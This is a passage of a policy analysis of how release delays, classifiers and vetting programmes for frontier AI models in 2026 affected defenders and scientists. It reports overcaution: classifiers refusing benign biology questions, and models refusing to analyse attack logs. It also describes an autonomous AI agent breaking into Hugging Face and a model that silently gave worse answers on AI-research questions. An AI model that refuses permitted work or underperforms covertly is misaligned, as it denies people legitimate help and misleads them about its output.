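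Release therefore gives new access to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated adversaries. The difference is modest, peaking at 11 percentage points after about 15 months at these rates. The public waited 63 days for a counterpart to Mythos Preview. After a delay of that length, 85 percent of adversaries and 89 percent of defenders would still have no substitute, so Commey's inversion matters mainly when a developer withholds a model for much longer.

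### Why faster adversaries don't settle the question

The table measures access to the model but not the harm that each group causes or prevents. If a defender with the model prevents as much harm as a sophisticated adversary with it causes, release has a net benefit of 0.11 (0.50 minus 0.39) across those two groups. But release also gives the model to almost all the opportunists. If they cause more than 0.11 times as much harm as the sophisticated adversaries, release does more harm than good at the one-year mark.

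The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. Release still adds more capability for adversaries (0.68 units) than for defenders (0.61 units). A developer that releases open weights can't take them back if the decision turns out to be wrong.

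Withholding a model does not deny a capability to an adversary who already has an adequate substitute. It can still be worth doing to keep the model from opportunists, but the developer has to weigh that benefit against the defensive work that withholding prevents.

Commey put these considerations into a larger calculation comparing four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. With the example values, early access for defenders came out best and open weights with safeguards a close second. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities,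 and they depend on the range of values tested. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3 percent when Commey widened the range and fell to 7.7 percent when he narrowed it.

No one has measured the two rates that the inversion depends on, and Commey calls his values illustrative. State actors evade Anthropic's controls, which suggests that λ is high for some adversaries but does not establish its value. For defenders, Commey cites a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines.

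The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because it implies that someone is as likely to find a substitute in the first month as in the twelfth. If competitors need at least six months to build a comparable model, few people will have one after three months, but Commey's rates imply that 21 percent of adversaries will. The model also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but one good open-weight release could reach adversaries and defenders on the same day, which would remove much of the gap between them.

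Commey's model is also difficult to apply to the delays of 2026. By "release" he means publishing the weights, and his "controlled access" covers any AI model that stays on the developer's computers. Anthropic's move from about 50 partners to public subscriptions therefore counts as controlled access throughout, although it made a great difference to the people who were waiting.

### When does a defender-first window work?

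A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have an AI model before the public does. In Commey's model, the window creates a head start only if defenders deploy protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Even a long window may not give them a head start, because they may spend all of it sorting through reports.

If defenders finish at a rate μ, adversaries finish at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 per year, which means defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection. At that baseline, the chance of success is 70 percent with a one-year window and 33 percent with a 63-day window. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), it is only 11 percent with a one-year window, and making the window longer hardly helps.

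For security work, Anthropic's period of restricted access did not fully end after 63 days, because only the Glasswing partners got the new model without its cybersecurity safeguards.

A patch can also help attackers, who may compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. This gives users less time to install a patch, so a window that produces many patches can leave those who are slow to install them more exposed for a while.

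Which defenders get access also matters. The April post on Schneier on Security argued that 50 companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. It singled out medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software, where Mythos was probably weaker on its own but could help an attacker who knew the field. It recommended giving access to specialists, including researchers in heart device security. Anthropic gave access to more healthcare and infrastructure organisations in June, and conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced tools.

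Commey's model has no separate group for scientists, but it can be extended by giving scientists without access their own λ. The same formula then applies, so restriction gives adversaries more use of the capability than scientists exactly when the adversaries' λ is higher. It may well be higher, because a university researcher will not steal a model and a virologist needs a substitute that answers questions about viruses. If scientists had the defenders' rate of 0.70, half would still be waiting after a year.

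The case for a defender-first window applies less easily to science. The delay gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can exploit its flaws, and people outside the programme can benefit because they use that software too. Scientists outside the programme get no similar benefit in their research. The delay holds up their experiments whether or not an adversary has the model, and each further week adds to the loss. The best window for software security can therefore be too long for science.

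### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a new model as a game with three players. An AI laboratory moves first. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it to a defender some weeks before an attacker, or keep it from both. The defender and attacker then race over one or more software flaws, each taking one action a week.

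An attacker has to find a flaw and build an attack, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The researchers used industry data on repair times to put that wait at nine weeks (63 days). At that pace, even a patch shipped on the day Mythos Preview reached its partners would have protected the last users only when Fable 5 came out.

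Each step except shipping succeeds with some probability each week, and a better model raises the probability. On average a step takes one divided by its probability, so the averages for a single flaw can be worked out from the researchers' estimates. With Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready in about 7 weeks and the defender ships in about 10. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about 12 weeks and the defender ships first. (These sums leave out the attacker's other route, which is to work backwards from a shipped patch.)

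In the full game, giving both sides better models did not help the defender much. As both moved from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which is negative because it measures damage, improved only from −13.79 to −13.22. When the attacker stayed one model behind, welfare improved to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the capability gap between the two sides, not on the level they share.

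For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. The 24-week head start improved welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release. For every pair of models, some head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of trials with randomly varied estimates.

The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. GPT-5.1 estimated the probabilities from benchmark results while playing five invented security experts. The comparison also changes the balance between attack and defence along with the shared level. In these estimates, the attacker's skill at building attacks grew 6.5-fold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the defender's skill at writing patches grew about 3.4-fold. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender would ship first on average, after about 35 weeks compared with the attacker's 39. Part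 of the harm that the researchers attribute to a higher shared level may therefore come from models improving faster at attack than at defence.

The game also makes a head start look easier than it is. It has one defender, who always gets the new model, and at most three flaws. Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws, and the queue for human review became the main obstacle. In the game, the attacker also cannot steal the model or find a substitute during the head start, which is the possibility Commey's model is about.

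Landolt and colleagues guessed that the laboratory loses 0.05 for each week it waits, one-twentieth of the damage that a fully exposed flaw does in a week of attacks. They tried other values and found that the best head start gets shorter as this loss rises. Above about 0.145 a week, a 24-week (168-day) head start would be worse than immediate release. The figure doesn't include the harm from delayed research, so the 168-day result is no guide to how long scientists should wait.

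### A delay in training postpones something else

Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. That differs from the purpose of a defender-first window, though better security would also slow adversaries who planned to steal the model, which in Commey's terms lowers their λ. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

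The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The main reason the delay is so short is probably that Anthropic's other research continues. When training starts in January, the company can use what its staff have learned in the meantime and make up most of the lost time.

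The group expects more from restricting a developer's own use of new models. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research throughout the coming period of rapid progress, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has proposed writing into law, would delay it by about two months.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days therefore applies to when a developer will have dangerous capabilities, but customers could still get the next model most of six weeks late. If a company instead withholds a finished model for six weeks but keeps using it internally, its own research need not slow down at all.

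## What could scientists not do with the public models, and who was let in?

From June 2026, professional biologists could subscribe to Anthropic's strongest public model but could not use it for much of their work, because questions about viruses, toxins or the design of molecules went to an older model. Anthropic opened an access programme for vetted life scientists in mid-September, about 100 days after the model's launch. OpenAI had offered vetted organisations a specialised biology model since April, at first only in the United States. Both companies mainly vet organisations, which makes access hard for independent researchers.

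### A launch for the life sciences, with biology blocked

Anthropic promoted Claude Fable 5 to life scientists when it launched the model on 9 June. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported the company's claim that Fable 5 was far ahead of other platforms in drug discovery and scientific research. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) presented similar claims to the health industry. But Fable 5's safety classifier blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. According to pharmaphorum, AI researchers quickly protested when they learned that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an earlier model.

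People complained that the model refused basic questions, and Anthropic later acknowledged that the first classifier had blocked requests that were "almost certainly benign". It said it had expected this to frustrate legitimate users. It had accepted the false positives because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a weapons developer abilities unavailable elsewhere. It also cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

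Anthropic estimated that waiting for finer safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Its introduction of a narrower classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, supports that estimate. If the company had held Fable 5 back until then, programmers and lawyers would have lost two months of use without any benefit to biologists.

However, blocking only one subject also weakens the commercial pressure to solve the problem. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5 from everyone, each week spent on the classifier would have cost it sales to all its customers. Because it blocked only biology, it lost far fewer sales.

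Anthropic could also have prepared a programme for vetted biologists before the launch. OpenAI had opened its vetted route almost two months earlier. Anthropic developed its own programme with the US government, which may have slowed it down. The June export controls may also have delayed it.

### What changed in August, and for whom

To narrow the block, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent.

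That figure is weak evidence about access for professional biologists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in early September, describes the 85 percent as a reduction in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose Fable 5 had blocked 100 questions, 90 from patients and students and 10 from laboratories. If the update let through 85 of the 90 and none of the 10, fallbacks would fall by 85 percent without helping any laboratory.

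| User | Typical request | From 9 June | From 7 August | From mid-September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Interpret a blood test | Usually an Opus model | Usually Fable 5 | Usually a Fable model |
| Student | Explain how cells divide | Usually an Opus model | Usually Fable 5 | Usually a Fable model |
| Laboratory biologist | Solve a problem with growing a virus | Opus model | Opus model | Claude Mythos 5.1 if approved, otherwise an Opus model |
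| Drug developer | Design a molecule that attaches to a protein | Opus model | Opus model | Claude Mythos 5.1 if approved, otherwise an Opus model |

Physicians and students therefore waited about two months for most of what they needed. Some medical questions may still have been blocked, because toxicology remained off limits and emergency physicians have to ask about toxins when they treat poisonings. A physician who also develops antiviral drugs could use Fable 5 for clinical work but not for that research.

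Anthropic kept the block on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist was much more likely to be blocked than a biologist who needed help with the statistics of a field survey.

Drug developers lost help with designing the drug itself. Medicines often work by attaching to a protein in the body. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1, the counterpart of Fable 5.1 for vetted users, design proteins to attach to 12 targets. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half of the designs attached, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent.

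On three of the targets, Claude's designs bound ten times as strongly as the best entries in competitions run by Adaptyv Bio. For one of these targets, a Nipah virus protein, Anthropic compared its designs only with entries aimed at the same part of the protein. An entry by Nick Boyd of Escalante Bio that targeted a different part bound about as strongly as Claude's best design. Even so, the results suggest that the blocked ability was valuable to drug developers.

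Anthropic's own researchers could already use its models for life science research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from Mythos and Opus models in August, while the company was blocking life science research in its most capable model for customers. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that the company also opened a biology laboratory in September.

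Outside the blocked subjects, scientists lost very little. Terminal-Bench-Science tests how well AI agents carry out scientific research tasks. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.2, its counterpart for vetted users, scored 75.3 percent. An average over all of science therefore hides most of the harm to virologists and drug designers.

### What happens to a blocked request

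Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected programs. A biologist can therefore trigger a block without typing anything about a restricted subject, for example by attaching a set of papers that includes one on virology.

In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model then answers, with a notice that the model has changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the blocked request is still in the conversation and can trigger another block. Opus may also refuse, because it has its own safeguards.

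The programming interface does not automatically switch models when a request is blocked. Unless the customer has set up a fallback, the blocked request returns a success code with a note that the model stopped. A laboratory that runs thousands of requests overnight could find gaps in its results if its software doesn't check for that note.

Biologists may also have to pay for requests that Fable refuses. Anthropic charges for a biology request blocked before the model writes anything, but not for a cybersecurity request blocked at the same point. It does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and because, as of September, false positives were rarest in biology and the other categories it charges for. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request with 100,000 tokens of papers attached would cost $1. If Opus then answers, the customer pays for that answer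 too.

### Measuring refusals: BioTIER

To measure how well AI models separate dangerous biology from ordinary science, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, wrote a test of 542 prompts. Most of them work at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The test has three tiers:

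- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse these requests from general users.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern (149 prompts) covers topics such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models should refuse general users but answer verified researchers.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including general or widely known information about risky subjects. Models should answer everyone.

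The hazardous-refusal score is the percentage of prompts in the first two tiers that a model refuses. The benign-answer score is the percentage of Related Biology prompts that it answers. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each model. If the developer's system blocked the request, they counted a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. A useful answer with a warning attached still counted as an answer, but a response that gave only general information instead counted as a refusal.

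Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. Most of the models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts. Almost all the models that refused many harmless prompts were Claude models, which were also the best at refusing hazardous ones. The harmless questions they refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, not about general biology.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeated the October test because developers can change safeguards after a model's release. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. On 29 October, Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the harmless prompts. A week later it answered 56.7 percent, and its refusals of hazardous prompts had barely changed.

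| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the original test | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in the original test | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97–99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, in the original test | 5.6% | About 98–100% |

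The rise amounts to answering about 82 of the 144 harmless prompts, up from about 54. It shows that Anthropic had been blocking many questions unnecessarily, since it could answer them without answering noticeably more of the hazardous ones. After the change, Opus 5.5 still refused more than two-fifths of the harmless prompts.

Anthropic counts biology among the categories in which its false positive rates are lowest, but a rate that is low across all customers can still be high for some biologists. Suppose customers send 1,000 harmless requests, ten of which come close to a dangerous subject in biology, and the classifier blocks six of those ten and nothing else. It has blocked 0.6 percent of all harmless requests, but 60 percent of those from a biologist who works near that boundary. BioTIER deliberately includes many such questions, so its scores exaggerate how often an ordinary customer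 will be refused, but are a better guide for people who study pathogens.

Even a model with a perfect score would refuse questions that virologists ask in their normal work. The test treats refusing the 149 dual-use prompts as correct because the user is unverified, but many of those prompts cover routine tasks, such as measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. A model that refuses about 99 percent of the hazardous prompts therefore gives an unverified virologist almost no help with them.

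The test also leaves out some of the help that users get, because it counts a block as a refusal even where an older model would answer instead, as happens in Anthropic's apps. It records whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, so people whom Claude refuses can easily get some answer elsewhere, though a scientist would still have to check whether it was any good.

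### How the Life Sciences Verification Program works

On 27 August, Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 seats on a subscription plan. Standard seats were free for a year, and seats with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. Only principal investigators (heads of research groups) or their equivalents at academic or nonprofit institutions could register. Any researcher could also apply for credits of up to $50,000 per project. But biologists and chemists remained limited to Opus models for their professional work, whether or not they paid.

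Until then, most of the scientists in Anthropic's credit programme had worked in biology, so the company was paying for biologists to use its models while withholding its best one from them. It kept expanding this support, and Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced 20 partners on 28 October.

To use a Mythos model for biology, a scientist has to go through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by 27 August, 79 days after the launch of Fable 5. In early September, R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. Anthropic opened it more widely in mid-September.

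Having a Mythos model for security work did not help a biologist before then, because Anthropic restricted research biology in Mythos 5 as well.

The programme lifts some safeguards so that vetted biologists can use the model for professional research and development, but its other restrictions, including those on hacking, stay in place. The programme covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. Covering Opus has become more important since the release of Opus 5.5, because that model's safeguards now limit biologists more than its abilities do. In Anthropic's protein-design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent without safeguards, compared with 79.1 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

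Customers who use Mythos models must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. These records can help Anthropic notice a suspicious series of requests when each one looks harmless by itself. But a drug company may not want anyone else to store its unpublished designs.

Anthropic's answer to this is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which the customer stores the prompts and answers on its own cloud infrastructure. Automated monitoring checks them there, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. Anthropic began introducing the system in stages in the autumn. Until it is available to them, eligible customers in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme who already have an agreement that the company will keep no data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

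In November, vetted life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still advised against using any Fable model, including Fable 5.2, for professional biology research or drug development. When a Fable model blocked a biology question, Opus 5 answered instead, even though Opus 5.5 was already available. Five months after Fable 5's launch, general release had still not given biologists without approval the model they needed.

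### OpenAI's route: GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI gave life scientists a separate family of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first on 16 April, as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). The Decoder reported that at first only qualified business customers in the United States could use it. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, 148 days after the first American customers got access.

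OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing papers, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI gives to a limited number of approved organisations. Organisations with Discovery access must pass another review to get Research access. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, presumably because it has checked them less thoroughly.

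An organisation applies in several steps:

1. A member with authority to represent the organisation signs in and completes its verification.
2. The applicant describes the research and the intended use, and reviews the options for handling data.
3. OpenAI reviews the application and decides on the level of access.
4. A verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices and authorises activation.
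5. The organisation gives individual scientists permission to use the model.

Even after approval, scientists at large organisations may have to wait for an administrator to turn on GPT-6 Rosalind Research. In these organisations' workspaces, the model is off by default during an initial two-week preview.

Laboratories at US universities can apply for free seats through the Rosalind Academic Plan. The plan does not include the programming interface, so laboratories cannot use it to connect GPT-Rosalind to their own software. It also does not automatically include the data protections in OpenAI's contracts with large organisations, which could rule the plan out for some research with patient data.

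OpenAI has a separate trusted access programme for using its general models in biology. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, biosafety and supervised scientific education. OpenAI asks organisations that apply to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct and basic protections against insider misuse, such as regular access reviews. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

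OpenAI therefore had a biology model for vetted companies five months before Anthropic's programme opened more widely. But a specialised model doesn't always replace a stronger general one, and access to one Rosalind model doesn't guarantee access to the newest one.

### Who is left out

The rules put the same scientist in a very different position depending on employer and country.

| Route | Who can apply | Where | What it offers |
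|---|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | US organisations only in early September, with wider access planned | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer limits on biology |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business contract | Worldwide since 11 September | An older Rosalind model for everyday research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | Worldwide since 11 September | The newest Rosalind model |
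| Rosalind Academic Plan | University laboratories | United States | Free seats, without the programming interface |

Independent scientists have the fewest options. OpenAI accepts applications for GPT-Rosalind only from organisations, and buying a subscription does not help. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 likewise describes access for vetted organisations. Individuals can get access for security work more easily, because Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts customers on paid plans, including the individual Pro plan. The program shows that a company can vet people without a large employer behind them, though a mistake in biology could be harder to repair than one in security.

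Small institutions can apply to some of the programmes, but applying is harder for them. A drug company with thousands of employees already has lawyers, security staff and a system for reporting misconduct. A start-up with three scientists may have to set up these controls first, which takes time away from research. Some requirements also make little sense at that size. For example, it is hard to report misconduct anonymously in a company of three people.

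Scientists outside the United States may be held back by their own university. A virologist in Ohio can apply for the Academic Plan for one laboratory, but a virologist in Nigeria studying the same virus needs a university that has a business contract with OpenAI and is willing to apply. In early September, the Nigerian virologist could not use Mythos 5.1 either, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit international partners as soon as possible.

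Restricting access to known organisations has a security benefit, because a university can confirm that an applicant works there, oversee the laboratory and discipline someone who misuses the model. But these checks measure how easy an applicant is to verify, and a careful independent scientist can be harder to verify than a careless employee of a large company.

### Limits on AI research

Fable 5 also restricted some of the work of AI researchers. At launch, the model gave worse answers to certain questions about developing frontier language models, and users saw no sign that the answers were limited. Within days, Anthropic replaced these hidden limits with visible fallbacks.

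A hidden limit can harm research more than an open refusal. If a model gives a poor answer without warning, a researcher may conclude that the idea was bad or that the model lacks the ability. Anyone comparing models could publish a score that is too low. When a fallback is visible, the researcher can repeat the work with another model or report that the safeguards interfered. Anthropic reported such interference in its own September comparison, which included a test of computer use. Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task in that test where its safeguards intervened.

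The remaining limits are narrow. Anthropic lists systems for training a model across many computers, the design of machine learning chips, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Opus 5 answers requests in these areas. Most academic AI research doesn't involve such work, but the limits can affect university groups that train large models or design new hardware.

Anthropic also blocks attempts to extract a Fable model's reasoning, and no other model answers instead. This protects against distillation but may hinder researchers who study how models reach their answers. Vetting does not solve the problem for them, because the two routes Anthropic announced to Mythos 5.1 were for cybersecurity and the life sciences, not AI research.

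## How much research is lost when access comes late?

No study has yet measured how much scientific research was lost to the release delays of 2026. The closest study followed software developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June. It found no clear loss, probably because an older model could do most of their work. Losses were larger in older cases from genetics and earth science, where scientists had no good substitute and the restrictions lasted at least a year. Some of those losses were still visible years later.

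### Software developers without Fable 5

The June export controls kept Fable 5 from all customers for 19 days, until 1 July. This created a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes access for some people and not others, so the two groups can be compared. Hua (2026) used it in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* to test whether developers got less done without the stronger model.

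Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The data came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to projects through pull requests. Accepting a change is called merging it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can credit the model by name in a pull request, so Hua could see which model a developer had used.

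The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other over the same days. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a fault at GitHub, cancels out. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the withdrawal. They looked alike before Fable 5 came out, with about 92 percent of pull requests merged within a week in each group.

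Fable 5 users switched models within a day. Among their pull requests that credited Claude, the share naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3 percent to 0.9 percent, and most of the rest then named Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the withdrawal. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so there may have been no effect. These developers opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the withdrawal, compared with 4.8 before the model's release.

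Fable 5 had scored 80.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of programming ability, compared with 69.2 percent for Opus 4.8. In Hua's view, this lead made so little difference because developers mostly give AI models tasks that the older model can already do. When Fable 5 came back, only 26.9 percent of the group's pull requests named it. However, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and one developer's settings left the model's name off many pull requests.

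The study could easily have missed a real loss. Almost all pull requests were merged, so a better model could hardly raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95 percent themselves, so a merge shows that the developer was satisfied but is weak evidence of the code's quality. The main estimate also rests on only about 7 percent of the developers' pull requests, because the others did not credit Claude. The developers had used Fable 5 for three days before they lost access, which is hardly enough time to start a project that depends on it.

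Hua also looked at five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next, among 1,208 developers. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). This is weaker evidence of cause because the developers chose when to switch, but the result was much the same even though nobody had taken a model away from them.

Even if Hua had studied scientists, the withdrawal could not have shown how much research was lost to the block on biology. Fable 5 was already routing biologists' questions to Opus 4.8, so a virologist had access to the same model before and after 12 June.

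Substitutes matter for other resources too. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, studied US laboratories that had to wait for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to renew a grant. Over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month and by more than 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the cut fell on payments to employees, and scientists with other grants cut less. Because a laboratory already depends on its grant, a late renewal is more like losing a model in the middle of a project than getting a new one late. Still, the study shows that a short interruption can do a lot of damage when there is no substitute.

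### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

A delay also ends early if outsiders can build their own version of the tool. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in Nature on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them, including possible drugs. The companies did not release the code, but they offered a free website for non-commercial work, with a daily limit on predictions and no way to test most new drug candidates.

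More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal, partly because they could not check the results or build on them. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November, 187 days after publication. Academics could then apply for the weights, but companies still could not use them.

By November some scientists no longer needed the original model because they could use substitutes. The Chinese technology company Baidu had released HelixFold3 in the summer. In September, about four months after the Nature paper, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which drug companies could also use. Companies could end their wait only by using a substitute.

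The amount of research lost to the wait is unknown. The copies arrived quickly because the paper described the method in detail and most of the training data were public. Developers of frontier models usually keep both secret, and those models cost far more to train. Four months is therefore probably too short an estimate for copying most of the models that developers withheld in 2026, though a specialised model may be enough for a specialised task.

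### Getting round a ban

Some people get round a restriction instead of waiting for a substitute. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers on GitHub in Italy with those in other European countries. They first reported that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to bypass internet blocks.

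Their later analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that for a short time without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Hua notes that the experienced programmers' overall output did not change. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues studied the same ban in *Beyond Code* (2025) and estimated that access to ChatGPT raises programmers' productivity by about 6 percent.

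These results are hard to reconcile, and all of them probably understate how much ChatGPT helped its users. Italians who kept using it through a foreign connection still count as people without access, which shrinks the measured difference between people with and without access. The ban also applied to the ChatGPT of early 2023, which was far weaker than the models of 2026.

Scientists also got round country restrictions. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, in *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), trained a program to recognise abstracts polished by ChatGPT from words such as "delve", which early versions overused. They estimated that by August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT for about one in eight preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The estimated share was higher in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable.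 This pattern began before Chinese scientists had a major legal alternative.

The study measured help with writing, which is more useful to scientists who are not native English speakers. That may explain why scientists in the restricted countries used the tool more. The study still shows that blocking access by country stopped few of the scientists who wanted the tool.

The restrictions of 2026 are harder to evade than ChatGPT's early country restrictions. Faking a computer's location is easier than posing as an approved company with a verified administrator, and it doesn't help a scientist get past the classifiers on the public models. A scientist who lied to get access would also risk losing the account and perhaps a job. ChatGPT's early years are therefore poor evidence that vetted access hinders honest scientists only a little.

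### Postponed or abandoned?

Scientists who cannot get a tool may do the same work later or never do it. The best evidence on this comes from the race to sequence the human genome (read it letter by letter). The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and put its results in the public domain. A private company, Celera, began sequencing in 1999, published an incomplete draft in 2001 and then stopped. It kept contractual rights over each gene that it alone had sequenced until the public project sequenced that gene too. The public project had sequenced all of them by 2003, as everyone had expected.

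The restriction was mild by the standards of 2026. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research but could not pass it on, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew the data would be free within two years.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3 percent of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

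Part of this gap exists because the public project had sequenced some medically important genes first, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. To separate this from the effect of Celera's rights, Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001. She also compared the same genes before and after Celera's rights ended. The percentages in the table are relative to the average gene.

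| Comparison | Papers | Genes with a suspected link to a disease or other trait |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes and others, unadjusted | 0.88 fewer by 2009 (40%) | 16 points lower (36%) |
| Adjusted for papers before 2001 | 0.33 fewer by 2009 (15%) | 16 points lower (35%) |
| Same gene, before and after the rights ended | 0.11 fewer a year (45%) | 8 points lower (22%) |

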